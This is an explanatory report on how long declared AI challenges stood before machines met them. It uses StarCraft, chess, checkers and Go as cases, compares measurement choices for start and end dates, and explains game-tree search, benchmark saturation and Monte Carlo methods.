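# How long declared AI challenges stood before machines met them

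## What counts as a declared challenge and how the waiting time is measured

A declared challenge is a task, such as beating the world chess champion, that someone has publicly named as a goal or test for machines, with a stated or implied standard of success. Its waiting time is the number of years between its declaration and the first machine solution that people accept. Both dates are open to argument, so defensible waiting times for the video game StarCraft range from sixteen months to more than 21 years.

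### Matches, prizes, benchmarks and open problems

In the best-known match against a champion, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a world champion and the top-rated player, under tournament conditions in 1997. The title was split at the time, and Anatoly Karpov held the international chess federation's version. But the rules of chess already settled what counted as winning a game, so nobody had to invent a standard for machines. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the attractions of games in general. Game makers design them to be difficult and interesting for people, so a researcher cannot tune the task to suit the algorithm.

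A prize adds written rules, a judge and a sum of money. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a course through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle travelled eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005, and a Stanford University car won. The waiting time for a prize is usually easy to measure, because the sponsor announces both the offer and the winner.

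A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of 164 short programming problems, and a system scores by writing code that passes each problem's tests. Benchmarks are easy to run and always produce a score, but many of their makers never said what score would count as success.

Open mathematical problems, by contrast, have a clear end date but an uncertain start date. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 a theorem-proving program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved that they are. The problem had remained open for 63 years, but Robbins posed it to mathematicians before electronic computers existed, so the waiting time for machines was much shorter.

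### Human baselines and saturation

When a benchmark has no set target, people usually use a human baseline, which is the human score that a machine must match. That score depends on who took the test and how. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, which compared machines with very different groups of people. A machine had to fold laundry as well as the median clothing-store employee, match a bilingual person with no skill as a translator on one translation milestone, outperform professional game testers at Atari games, and beat the fastest runners in a five-kilometre race through city streets. A robot that folds as well as the median employee may still be years from matching the best one, so the choice of comparison can greatly change the date of success.

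Saturation is a separate matter. A saturated benchmark is one whose top systems score near its ceiling and can no longer be told apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, leave human scores out of their definition, since these are often unavailable or inconsistent, and compute an index from the leaderboard alone. They take the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and divide it by the standard error of that gap:

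R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of test items. Taking its square root keeps a few very large tests from dominating the comparison. The index is S = exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the differences between the five systems are within the noise and near 0 when they are much larger.

On a test of 10,000 items where the best system scores 92 percent and the fifth 90 percent, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5 and S is about 0.78, which is in the band labelled high saturation. With n in place of its square root, the standard error shrinks to 0.4 points and S drops almost to zero. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. The ranking of the benchmarks is more robust than that count, because it barely changed when they switched to the full n, while only 18 percent of the benchmarks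 stayed in the same one of five bands.

Systems can reach human level on a benchmark years before or after it saturates. They can all pass the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another. Their scores can also cluster far below that baseline. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

### Four clocks, with StarCraft as the example

StarCraft, which Blizzard released in 1998, is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. StarCraft II followed in 2010. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat a top professional at StarCraft II. The waiting time before that win depends on which of four starting dates is used.

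One way to measure the waiting time is from the public declaration. *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017) announced the release of a set of research tools for the game on 9 August 2017. In the accompanying paper, Vinyals and colleagues called StarCraft II "a new grand challenge" and made defeating top human players the long-term objective. AlphaStar's win came sixteen months later. But the two companies had already made their collaboration public on 4 November 2016, according to *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, 2016).

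Buro and Furtak made a much older declaration in *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*, a condensed version of which appeared at a conference in 2003. They set out to build systems that could outperform human experts at real-time strategy games, with StarCraft as one example, and rated the chance of a strong system "within a couple of years" as good. Measured from 2003, the wait was about fifteen years, although they had named a genre of games and DeepMind named one game. Buro and Furtak were also trying to get a field going, while DeepMind was announcing a project that it already had the people and computers to pursue. A laboratory that declares a challenge when it is ready to work on it will tend to record a short wait.

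The second clock starts at the first serious attempt, so it measures how long people worked on the problem. Which attempts count as serious is a judgement, but organised competition is a reasonable sign. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, dates the first contests in the genre to 2006 and the first annual StarCraft contest to 2010. Twenty-eight teams entered the 2010 contest, according to UC Santa Cruz's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), and an expert human then beat the best program in an exhibition match. AlphaStar's win came about eight years later. Progress was slow for most of that time. The survey placed the best programs between D and D+ on one public ranking ladder, where average amateurs stood between C+ and B, and amateurs could still beat the best programs in 2017.

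A third way to measure the waiting time is to start when programs reach beginner level. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, uses this measure to ask how long machines take to cross the range of human skill. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) puts beginner level at 1998, the year the game came out, which gives about 21 years. The evidence for 1998 is thin. Korzekwa describes it as an uncertain impression from private discussions with people who write StarCraft programs. The 21-year figure also starts with StarCraft and ends with its sequel, StarCraft II. Counted from the sequel's release, the wait is a little over eight years.

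The fourth clock starts when experts make a forecast, so the wait they expected can be compared with the actual wait. Grace and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2016. The 24 researchers who answered the StarCraft question gave a median of six years until a program could beat the best players at least half the time. AlphaStar's win came two and a half years later, but it did not resolve the forecast or show that it was too slow. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that the question specified a program that received only a video of the screen. AlphaStar received lists of units and their properties straight from the game.

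The table shows the wait in years from each start date to AlphaStar's first win over a top professional and to its later result under tighter restrictions.

| Clock starts at | Date | To first win, 19 December 2018 | To result under tighter limits, 30 October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of StarCraft; beginner-level programs | March 1998 | 20.7 | 21.6 |
| Declared goal for the whole genre | 2003 | about 15 | about 16 |
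| First annual StarCraft contest | 2010 | about 8 | about 9 |
| Expert forecast | May–June 2016 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepMind's project announcement | November 2016 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepMind's research release | August 2017 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

StarCraft stood for about two years if measured from the 2017 research release, and about 21 years if measured from the game's release in 1998. Most of the apparent acceleration from chess's forty-year wait, measured from the first beginner-level chess program, to StarCraft's two-year wait comes from using different kinds of starting points.

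### Where the clock stops

Moving the end point shifts every StarCraft figure by the same ten months, which hardly matters for a wait of 21 years but lengthens a wait of sixteen months by more than half. The choice of end point therefore matters most for short, recent waits, which are the ones people cite as evidence of rapid progress.

The earliest candidate for the end of the waiting time is the first win. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reported a five-game sweep of Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz at StarCraft II in December 2018. By Korzekwa's account, Komincz finished about thirteenth in the 2018 championship standings. AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it, and many observers thought that it also won through superhuman speed and precision.

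Those complaints lead to a second candidate, a win under fair conditions. In another post that October, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) described a version with a camera view and a cap on its rate of actions, both approved by a professional player. It reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league, and rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. This test had stricter conditions but a lower bar for opposition, because a player rated above 99.8 percent of others can still lose to the very best. Neither result on its own amounts to beating the best humans on equal terms.

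Consistent superiority is a harder standard again, and in chess it came nine years after the famous match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first program of roughly beginner strength at 1957, on the basis of a published diagram whose own sources are unknown. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov came 40 years later. A single match does not prove the winner stronger in general, though, so AI Impacts stops the clock in 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2902 and the highest-rated human stood at 2851. That makes 49 years. (Programs and people earned these ratings largely in separate pools of opponents, so the crossing date is approximate.)

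In the board game Go, the same two standards give dates within months of each other. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a new version that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that if the May version could have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half. The argument assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so it would be weaker in StarCraft, where strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

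Such circles are one reason for a last and most demanding end point, robustness to adversaries who study the program for weaknesses. A challenge can have an accepted solution without having reached this end point. AlphaStar's opponents in the Grandmaster trial did not know whom they were playing, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* states that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable the program would be under repeated play. Komincz, looking at the restricted version, said that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

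### Challenges with no end date

A challenge that was still open when the data were gathered is right-censored, meaning that only a lower bound on its waiting time is known. For example, the screen-video version of the StarCraft forecast had stood for a little over three years when Korzekwa wrote in September 2019, so its correct entry at that date is "more than three years". Entering "three years" would understate the wait, and leaving the case out would cause right truncation, a bias that removes the slow challenges from among the recent ones. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics built for such data, includes open cases when estimating the survival function (the share of challenges still open at each age) and the hazard (the chance per year that an open challenge is met).

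A "more than" sign can also mean that the start date, rather than the end date, is unknown. Grace gives the climb from beginner to superhuman Go as more than 30 years. That climb ended in 2017, but programs had passed beginner level at some unknown date before 1987.

From here on, waiting times run from the public declaration of a challenge to its first accepted solution, unless labeled with the name of another measure. A solution counts as accepted if it met the standard in the declaration or, where the declaration had none, if the field generally treated the matter as settled. Where people disputed the first success, as with StarCraft II, the report gives both end dates.

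## Checkers and chess, 1950 to 1997

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty, although the basic method that eventually won was already in print. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had presented it at a convention in March 1949 and published it a year later.

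Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose chess because its rules and goal are exact, and because people generally believe that playing it well takes thought. He hoped that a solution would help with more important problems, such as translation and logical deduction. He asked only for a "tolerably good" game, perhaps comparable to a good human player's. The paper supplied a method but did not name the world champion as the target.

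### How a program searches a game tree

Shannon first ruled out perfect play. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He proposed instead that the program look a few moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is.

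The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's example, in a more compact notation, was

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. The first six letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M stands for legal moves. A king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else.

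The program then picks a move by minimax. It assumes Black will choose the reply with the lowest value, so it picks the White move whose lowest value is highest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. The other six values in this table are illustrative.

| White's move | Values after Black's three replies | Minimax value | Positions that alpha-beta evaluates |
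|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +3 | +1 | 3 |
| B | −2, −7, +3 | −7 | 1 |
| C | +5, −6, 0 | −6 | 2 |

Alpha-beta pruning, which is not in Shannon's paper, chooses the same move after evaluating six positions instead of nine. The program examines move A first and establishes that White can get at least +1. Black's first reply to move B gives −2, so B is worth at most −2 and the program skips the other two replies, which would have lowered B's value to −7. Black's first reply to move C doesn't rule it out, but the second does, so the program skips the third.

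The saving grows quickly with depth, which chess programmers measure in plies, or moves by one player. With ℓ moves in every position, a full search to depth d visits about ℓᵈ positions, while alpha-beta in the best case visits about the square root of that number, according to Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. With 30 moves in every position and a depth of six plies, this is about 27,000 positions instead of 729 million. The best case requires the program to try the strongest moves first, and even then each extra ply multiplies the work by about six.

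Shannon distinguished two ways of searching. A "type A" program examines every line to the same depth. He expected it to be slow and weak, partly because it might stop halfway through an exchange of queens and count one side as a queen ahead. A "type B" program follows checks and captures until the position is quiet, and skips moves that look pointless. He thought type B could play a fairly strong game at human speed.

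### Three ten-year clocks and a prize

On 14 November 1957, Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He wrote the address with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the wording of the forecast. Simon also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Only the chess prediction had a test that left little room for argument, and this report uses it to date the chess challenge.

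Simon had little evidence for his forecast, as he partly admitted. He said that there were still very few successful programs of this kind, and that several computers knew "the rudiments of chess". One of the first chess programs, written at Los Alamos in the mid-1950s, played on a six-by-six board without bishops and took twelve minutes to search four plies. *A short history of computer chess* reports that it beat a woman who had learned the game a week earlier. The day after Simon's address, the chess columnist of The Spectator (1957) reported a friend's similarly optimistic forecast that within ten years a machine would "make mincemeat of me".

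When the ten years ran out, the strongest program was Mac Hack VI, by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, writes on ChessBase that in 1967 it beat a player rated about 1500, and Greenblatt recalled its official rating as 1523. Under the chess rating formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent. Grandmasters need a rating of 2500, and Mac Hack would have scored about one point in 280 games against a player with that rating.

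The next ten-year forecast led to a bet. Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet* how David Levy, then Scottish champion, beat the Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at an Edinburgh conference in August 1968. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each. For most of the decade Levy saw no point in playing a formal match, because no program was good enough. In 1978 he beat Northwestern University's Chess 4.7 in Toronto by 3½ to 1½, losing one game, according to the game record on the Chessprogramming wiki. Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat him 4–0 in a 1989 match, 21 years after the bet.

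In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a world champion. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, the program had to win under standard tournament conditions. There were also smaller prizes for reaching master and international master strength, and Deep Thought's builders received $10,000 for the international master level in 1989. The top prize had no deadline and went unclaimed for 17 years.

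### Depth, hardware and ratings

Chess programs improved quickly in the 1970s. From 1970 their programmers met every year at a computer-only tournament and swapped ideas. One was to store positions already examined, so that the program didn't have to search them again when it reached them through a different order of moves. Another was iterative deepening, in which a program searches to one ply, then two, then three, and uses each search to decide which moves to try first in the next. Trying better moves first makes alpha-beta more effective. Monty Newborn, who co-organised the first tournament, credited iterative deepening with raising programs from good club standard almost to master level within a year or two.

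Later, Ken Thompson's Belle generated moves in special-purpose circuits. In the early 1980s, Belle and Cray Blitz became the first programs with provisional ratings above 2200, the usual threshold for a master. Carnegie Mellon's HiTech passed 2400 in 1988. Deep Thought then beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen and earned a rating of 2552.

To measure the value of depth, Thompson had Belle play against itself with different search limits. Each extra ply was worth about 200 rating points, Regan reports, but a follow-up experiment found smaller gains beyond seven plies. It was therefore uncertain whether deeper search could take a program to the championship, and specialists disagreed until late in the period. At a 1984 conference, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree that a computer would ever beat the best human. Garry Kasparov, the reigning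 champion, called the idea "Ridiculous!" in a 1989 interview translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*.

Two papers from 1990 disagreed about whether deeper search would be enough to produce a world champion. Hans Berliner, HiTech's designer, and his co-authors concluded from self-play experiments that it would not do so in the foreseeable future without more chess knowledge. Feng-hsiung Hsu and the Deep Thought team projected a rating of 3400 from a search of 14 or 15 plies with long extensions. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. The outcome fell between the two predictions, since Deep Blue added a good deal of chess knowledge as well as speed, and played well below 3400.

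### Deep Blue

IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team and began its own project in late 1989. Hsu recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that he had originally wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. The 1997 machine had 480 custom chips. Each held a move generator, an evaluation function and an alpha-beta search controller on more than a million transistors, compared with about 36,000 in Deep Thought's chip. Kasparov examined perhaps two positions a second, while the chips together examined about 200 million, enough to cover the billion positions in Shannon's three-move search in five seconds.

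Besides its speed, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit Deep Blue's complex evaluation function, its database of grandmaster games and its strong emphasis on search extensions, which follow forcing lines far beyond the normal depth. Deep Blue thus combined the broad search of Shannon's type A with the selective deepening of type B.

Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue 4 to 2 in February 1996. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, and IBM's team collected the Fredkin Prize that summer. Six games are too few to show how much the machine had improved. Regan later used a strong modern program to estimate playing strength from the quality of the moves. He rated Deep Blue at 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, each plus or minus about 200 points, and Kasparov at 2610 and 2585. On this measure, Deep Blue was already the more accurate player in 1996, although Regan cautions that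 accuracy does not capture how difficult a player makes the game for an opponent.

### Checkers

Checkers, called draughts in Britain, is a much smaller game than chess, and in the 1950s programs played it better. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the best-known checkers program of 1955 to 1965. It adjusted the weights in its evaluation function by playing, an idea that Shannon had considered possible but not yet practical. Journalists falsely reported that the program had beaten a master and solved the game. Samuel made neither claim, but the reports left the impression that checkers was no longer scientifically interesting, and most researchers moved to chess.

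Schaeffer's team at Alberta started work on its program, Chinook, in 1989 and soon aimed for the world title. The champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost five games since 1950. Chinook finished second to him in the 1990 US championship, which qualified it for a title match, but the checkers federations refused to let a computer play for a human title. Tinsley resigned his title and agreed to play anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship, and in 1992 Tinsley beat Chinook for it with four wins, two losses and 33 draws.

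For the rematch, Chinook had a faster computer, a large library of opening moves and a database giving the exact result of 148 billion endgame positions. Chinook and Tinsley met in Boston in August 1994 and drew all six games they played. Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health, and Chinook took the title by forfeit. Doctors diagnosed cancer days later, and he died the following April. Chinook never won a match against him, but in January 1995 it beat Don Lafferty, whom its developers considered the second-best human player, with one win, no losses and 31 draws. The wait therefore ended in 1994 if measured by the title, or in 1995 if measured by a match won over the board.

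Schaeffer and his colleagues went on to solve checkers, announcing in *Checkers is solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989, calculating backwards from positions with few pieces and forwards from the start until the two calculations met. The proof did not have to cover all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions in checkers, because showing that a player can hold a draw takes only one sufficient reply to each opposing move. An opponent can draw with the finished program but cannot beat it. There is no comparable proof for chess, which Shannon estimated to have about 10⁴³ positions, some 10²² times as many as checkers.

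### How long each game stood

The table gives two waits for each game. The first ends with the first title or match win, in August 1994 for checkers and May 1997 for chess. The second ends with a stricter result, which is the 2007 proof for checkers and, for chess, a program's rating passing the best human's in 2006.

| Clock starts at | Date | Years to first win | Years to stricter result |
|---|---|---|---|
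| Chess: Shannon's lecture | March 1949 | 48 | 57 |
| Chess: beginner-level program | 1957 | 40 | 49 |
| Chess: Simon's declaration and forecast | November 1957 | 39.5 | about 49 |
| Chess: first annual computer tournament | 1970 | 27 | 36 |
| Chess: Fredkin Prize | 1980 | 17 | 26 |
| Checkers: Samuel's program | 1955 | 39 | 52 |
| Checkers: Chinook project | 1989 | 5 | 18 |

AI Impacts estimates that checkers programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. The five-year figure is shorter because, like DeepMind's figure for StarCraft, it is measured from when a team was ready to work.

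Simon's forecast expired in November 1967, 29 and a half years before Deep Blue's win. He was right that searching a tree of moves with rules of thumb would be enough for chess, but he and Newell expected programs to reproduce human intuition and insight, and Deep Blue relied far more on calculation. The same approach was not enough for Go, because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it.

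Mac Hack's rating was about 1,330 points below Kasparov's peak. If each extra ply of search adds 200 points and takes six times the work, closing that gap requires searching roughly 150,000 times as many positions. IBM's paper *Deep Blue* reports that an MIT program of 1962 searched 1,100 positions a second, which makes the Deep Blue machine about 180,000 times faster. The two figures agree so closely partly by luck, because deeper search brought smaller gains and the software also improved. The increase in speed amounts to a doubling every two years. Ten years at the same pace gives a factor of 32, enough for just under two more plies, or about 400 rating points.

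## Go, 1968 to 2017

Faster hardware helped chess programs reach championship level, but for decades it helped Go programs much less. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. In November 1997, six months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the leading Go program still needed an eleven-stone head start to beat teenage trainees.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more empty territory, and captures enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. A weaker player can take a handicap by placing several stones before the opponent's first move. Amateur grades rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upwards, with about one handicap stone between neighbouring grades. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with grades only about a third of a stone apart.

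Handicaps were a convenient way to measure Go programs. From 1985 to 2000, the Ing Foundation in Taiwan sponsored an annual tournament for programs, and the winner could then play young trainee professionals for extra prizes. According to computer-go.info, a website that lists public matches between people and Go programs, these prizes ranged from 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for a win with a 17-stone handicap to 40 million (more than a million US dollars) for winning a seven-game match without a handicap. Programs had won the first four prizes by 1997, but none ever won the next, which required a win with nine stones.

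### Why chess methods failed

A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 250, according to Big Think. Deep Blue typically looked 12 plies ahead. Even with the best possible alpha-beta pruning, a search to that depth visits about 1.8 billion positions in chess and 240 trillion in Go. At its speed, Deep Blue would need nine seconds to complete the chess search and two weeks to complete the Go search.

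Evaluating positions was a worse problem. A chess program gets a useful estimate by adding up the values of the pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chip designer, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that settling the fate of a single group of stones could take a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A typical game has more than ten groups, and they affect one another. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012), the best evaluation formulas anyone had found judged positions about as well as a beginner.

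Hsu thought that brute force would work anyway, though nobody went on to build a champion Go program that way. He proposed null-move pruning, in which the program checks what happens if a player passes. If that player still has a good position after a shallow search, the program skips the full search of that line. Hsu estimated that this would cut the effective number of moves per turn to its fourth root, which is about four for Go, compared with about six for chess with alpha-beta alone. He also proposed storing the results of local fights and reusing them elsewhere in the tree, and he expected hardware a million times as fast as Deep Blue within a decade.

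### Monte Carlo tree search

The method that brought rapid progress replaced the evaluation function with random games. From a given position, the program plays out the rest of the game thousands of times, choosing random moves for both sides. The share of these games that Black wins is a rough estimate of how good the position is for Black. Random play is a poor model of a strong opponent, but it separates positions that are easy to win from those where only a few precise moves work.

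Monte Carlo tree search uses the results to decide which moves deserve more attention. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring moves down its tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Random playout: it plays random legal moves for both sides to the end of the game.
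4. Update: it adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed through in the tree, and discards the random moves.

In September 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for the selection step, called UCT. When it is Black's turn in position s, each move a gets the score

Z(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here N(s) is the number of simulations from the position, N(s, a) is the number that included the move, and W(s, a) is how many of those Black won. The first term is the move's winning rate. The second is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its size.

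Suppose C is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has won 60 of 80 and move B has won 12 of 20. A scores 0.75 + 0.24 = 0.99 and B scores 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08, so B gets the next simulation even though its winning rate is lower. If B then loses three times in a row, its score falls to 0.97 and the program goes back to A. UCT is certain to find the best move with enough simulations, but that can take impractically long.

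Programmers therefore added shortcuts. One, RAVE, pools results for the same move across different positions, because a good point on a Go board often stays good when stones appear elsewhere. After adopting RAVE, the program MoGo played best with C set to zero, which removes the bonus. Programmers also replaced purely random playouts with ones that favoured natural replies, such as rescuing stones from immediate capture.

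When time is up, the program usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest winning rate. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains that 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials is much better evidence for a move than 7 wins in 10.

The strongest programs of the older kind ranked about 6 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server. By the time Gelly and colleagues wrote, Zen had reached 4 dan, nine grades higher, which put it in the top 5 percent of ranked players there. The new method could also use more hardware, since different processors can run different simulations. In 2007, MoGo won a game against a professional on a small nine-by-nine board. The table, drawn from computer-go.info's list, shows wins over professionals on the full board.

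| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap in stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 |

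### A century, then a decade

The best-known long forecast dates from 1997, when Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. Hut was an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, and was not speaking for AI researchers. Results available at the time pointed to a much shorter wait, of roughly fifteen years if progress stayed steady. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* puts progress in the Ing matches at a little under one stone a year. The best program was then about 11 stones behind the trainees, who were about three stones behind the best professionals.

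In a 2007 article, Hsu correctly predicted that a machine of world-champion level could be built within ten years, but he was wrong about the method. He expected brute force to succeed and Monte Carlo methods to play no significant part. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a reply to his article, called Monte Carlo methods the most promising direction.

The forecast people most often compare with AlphaGo's results came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. Levinovitz (2014) covered that spring's computer Go events for Wired in *The Mystery of Go* and asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered. "But I do not like to make predictions." Levinovitz thought even ten years might be too optimistic. He found that almost all programmers expected machines to win eventually, but many Go players doubted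 it.

Other writers soon made this guess sound firmer. In its summary of the Wired article, Big Think attributed to "experts" a prediction that computer dominance was at least ten years away. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, the post that announced DeepMind's program, also cited unnamed experts who expected at least another ten years. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated the "at least". Coulom had given ten years as a rough guess, not as a minimum. His view was probably common, since he led one of the two strongest projects and Levinovitz met plenty of people who were more pessimistic. But these accounts give no poll or list of names to show a consensus.

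The handicap record could support an earlier date. The number of stones programs needed fell by five between August 2008 and March 2012, and a straight line through those two points reaches an even game in early 2015. But progress then stalled, and in 2014 Crazy Stone still needed four stones against Yoda. A line from 2008 to 2014 reaches an even game in 2018. Grace found that Zen's rating on KGS rose by close to one dan a year, which also gives 2018 if four stones remained in 2014.

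These extrapolations are crude. One win at a given handicap does not prove that the handicap made the players equal, and the programs ran on anything from desktop computers to supercomputers. Still, the long-run trend in 2014 implied a date about six years earlier than Coulom's. Someone who gave more weight to the recent standstill could reasonably have agreed with him. That summer, Schaeffer and colleagues also noted that progress had slowed. They expected programs to match the grandmasters eventually but gave no date.

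### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections. The policy network estimates which moves a strong player would consider, so the search can ignore most of the 250 or so legal moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, which supplies the evaluation function that Go programs had always lacked.

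According to Silver and Hassabis, the policy network first learned from 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict the expert's choice 57 percent of the time. The previous record was 44 percent. The network then played thousands of games against versions of itself, and training reinforced the choices that led to wins. After that it could beat the strongest existing programs without any search. The value network learned from these self-play games.

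With search, AlphaGo running on a single machine won all but one of 500 games against other leading programs. In October 2015 a larger version beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional in an even game on the full board. DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016. One researcher, in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), called it a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue, but noted that Deep Blue had beaten the best player in the world.

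In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading players of the previous decade, 4–1 in Seoul. Lee had said he was confident of winning. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0.

AlphaGo arrived only two or three years earlier than the long-run trend suggested, but it was far ahead of other programs. Eight days after the Lee match ended, Zen beat a 9-dan professional who had given it a three-stone handicap. Hardware explains part of the gap, since the version of AlphaGo that played Fan used 1,202 processors as well as graphics chips. Hardware cannot explain most of the gap, because AlphaGo could also beat the other programs after giving them four free moves. Later in 2016, after DeepMind had published its method, Zen ran on two processors and four graphics cards and won one of three even games against the 9-dan Chikun Cho.

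The table gives the wait in years to the Lee and Ke matches.

| Clock starts at | Date | To Lee match, March 2016 | To Ke match, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Go program | 1968 | about 48 | about 49 |
| First Ing tournament | 1985 | about 31 | about 32 |
| Hut's forecast | 1997 | about 19 | about 20 |
| UCT paper | September 2006 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Hsu's forecast | 2007 | about 9 | about 10 |
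| Coulom's forecast in print | May 2014 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The Ing tournament is the best starting point for a declared challenge because it had public prizes and written conditions. But its top prize required only an even match against trainees, and AlphaGo had passed that level by the time it beat Fan.

### A blind spot in superhuman programs

Go programs had a history of losing badly to people who studied them. In 1995 HandTalk beat two of three strong trainees with a 13-stone handicap, which would make it only about three stones weaker than the 5-kyu amateur Jean-loup Gailly. But in 1998 Gailly, who had played many games against it to find its weaknesses, gave it 17 stones and won. He played the commercial version, which may have been weaker. Computer-go.info's editor thought Monte Carlo programs would be harder to exploit this way, because their play is partly random.

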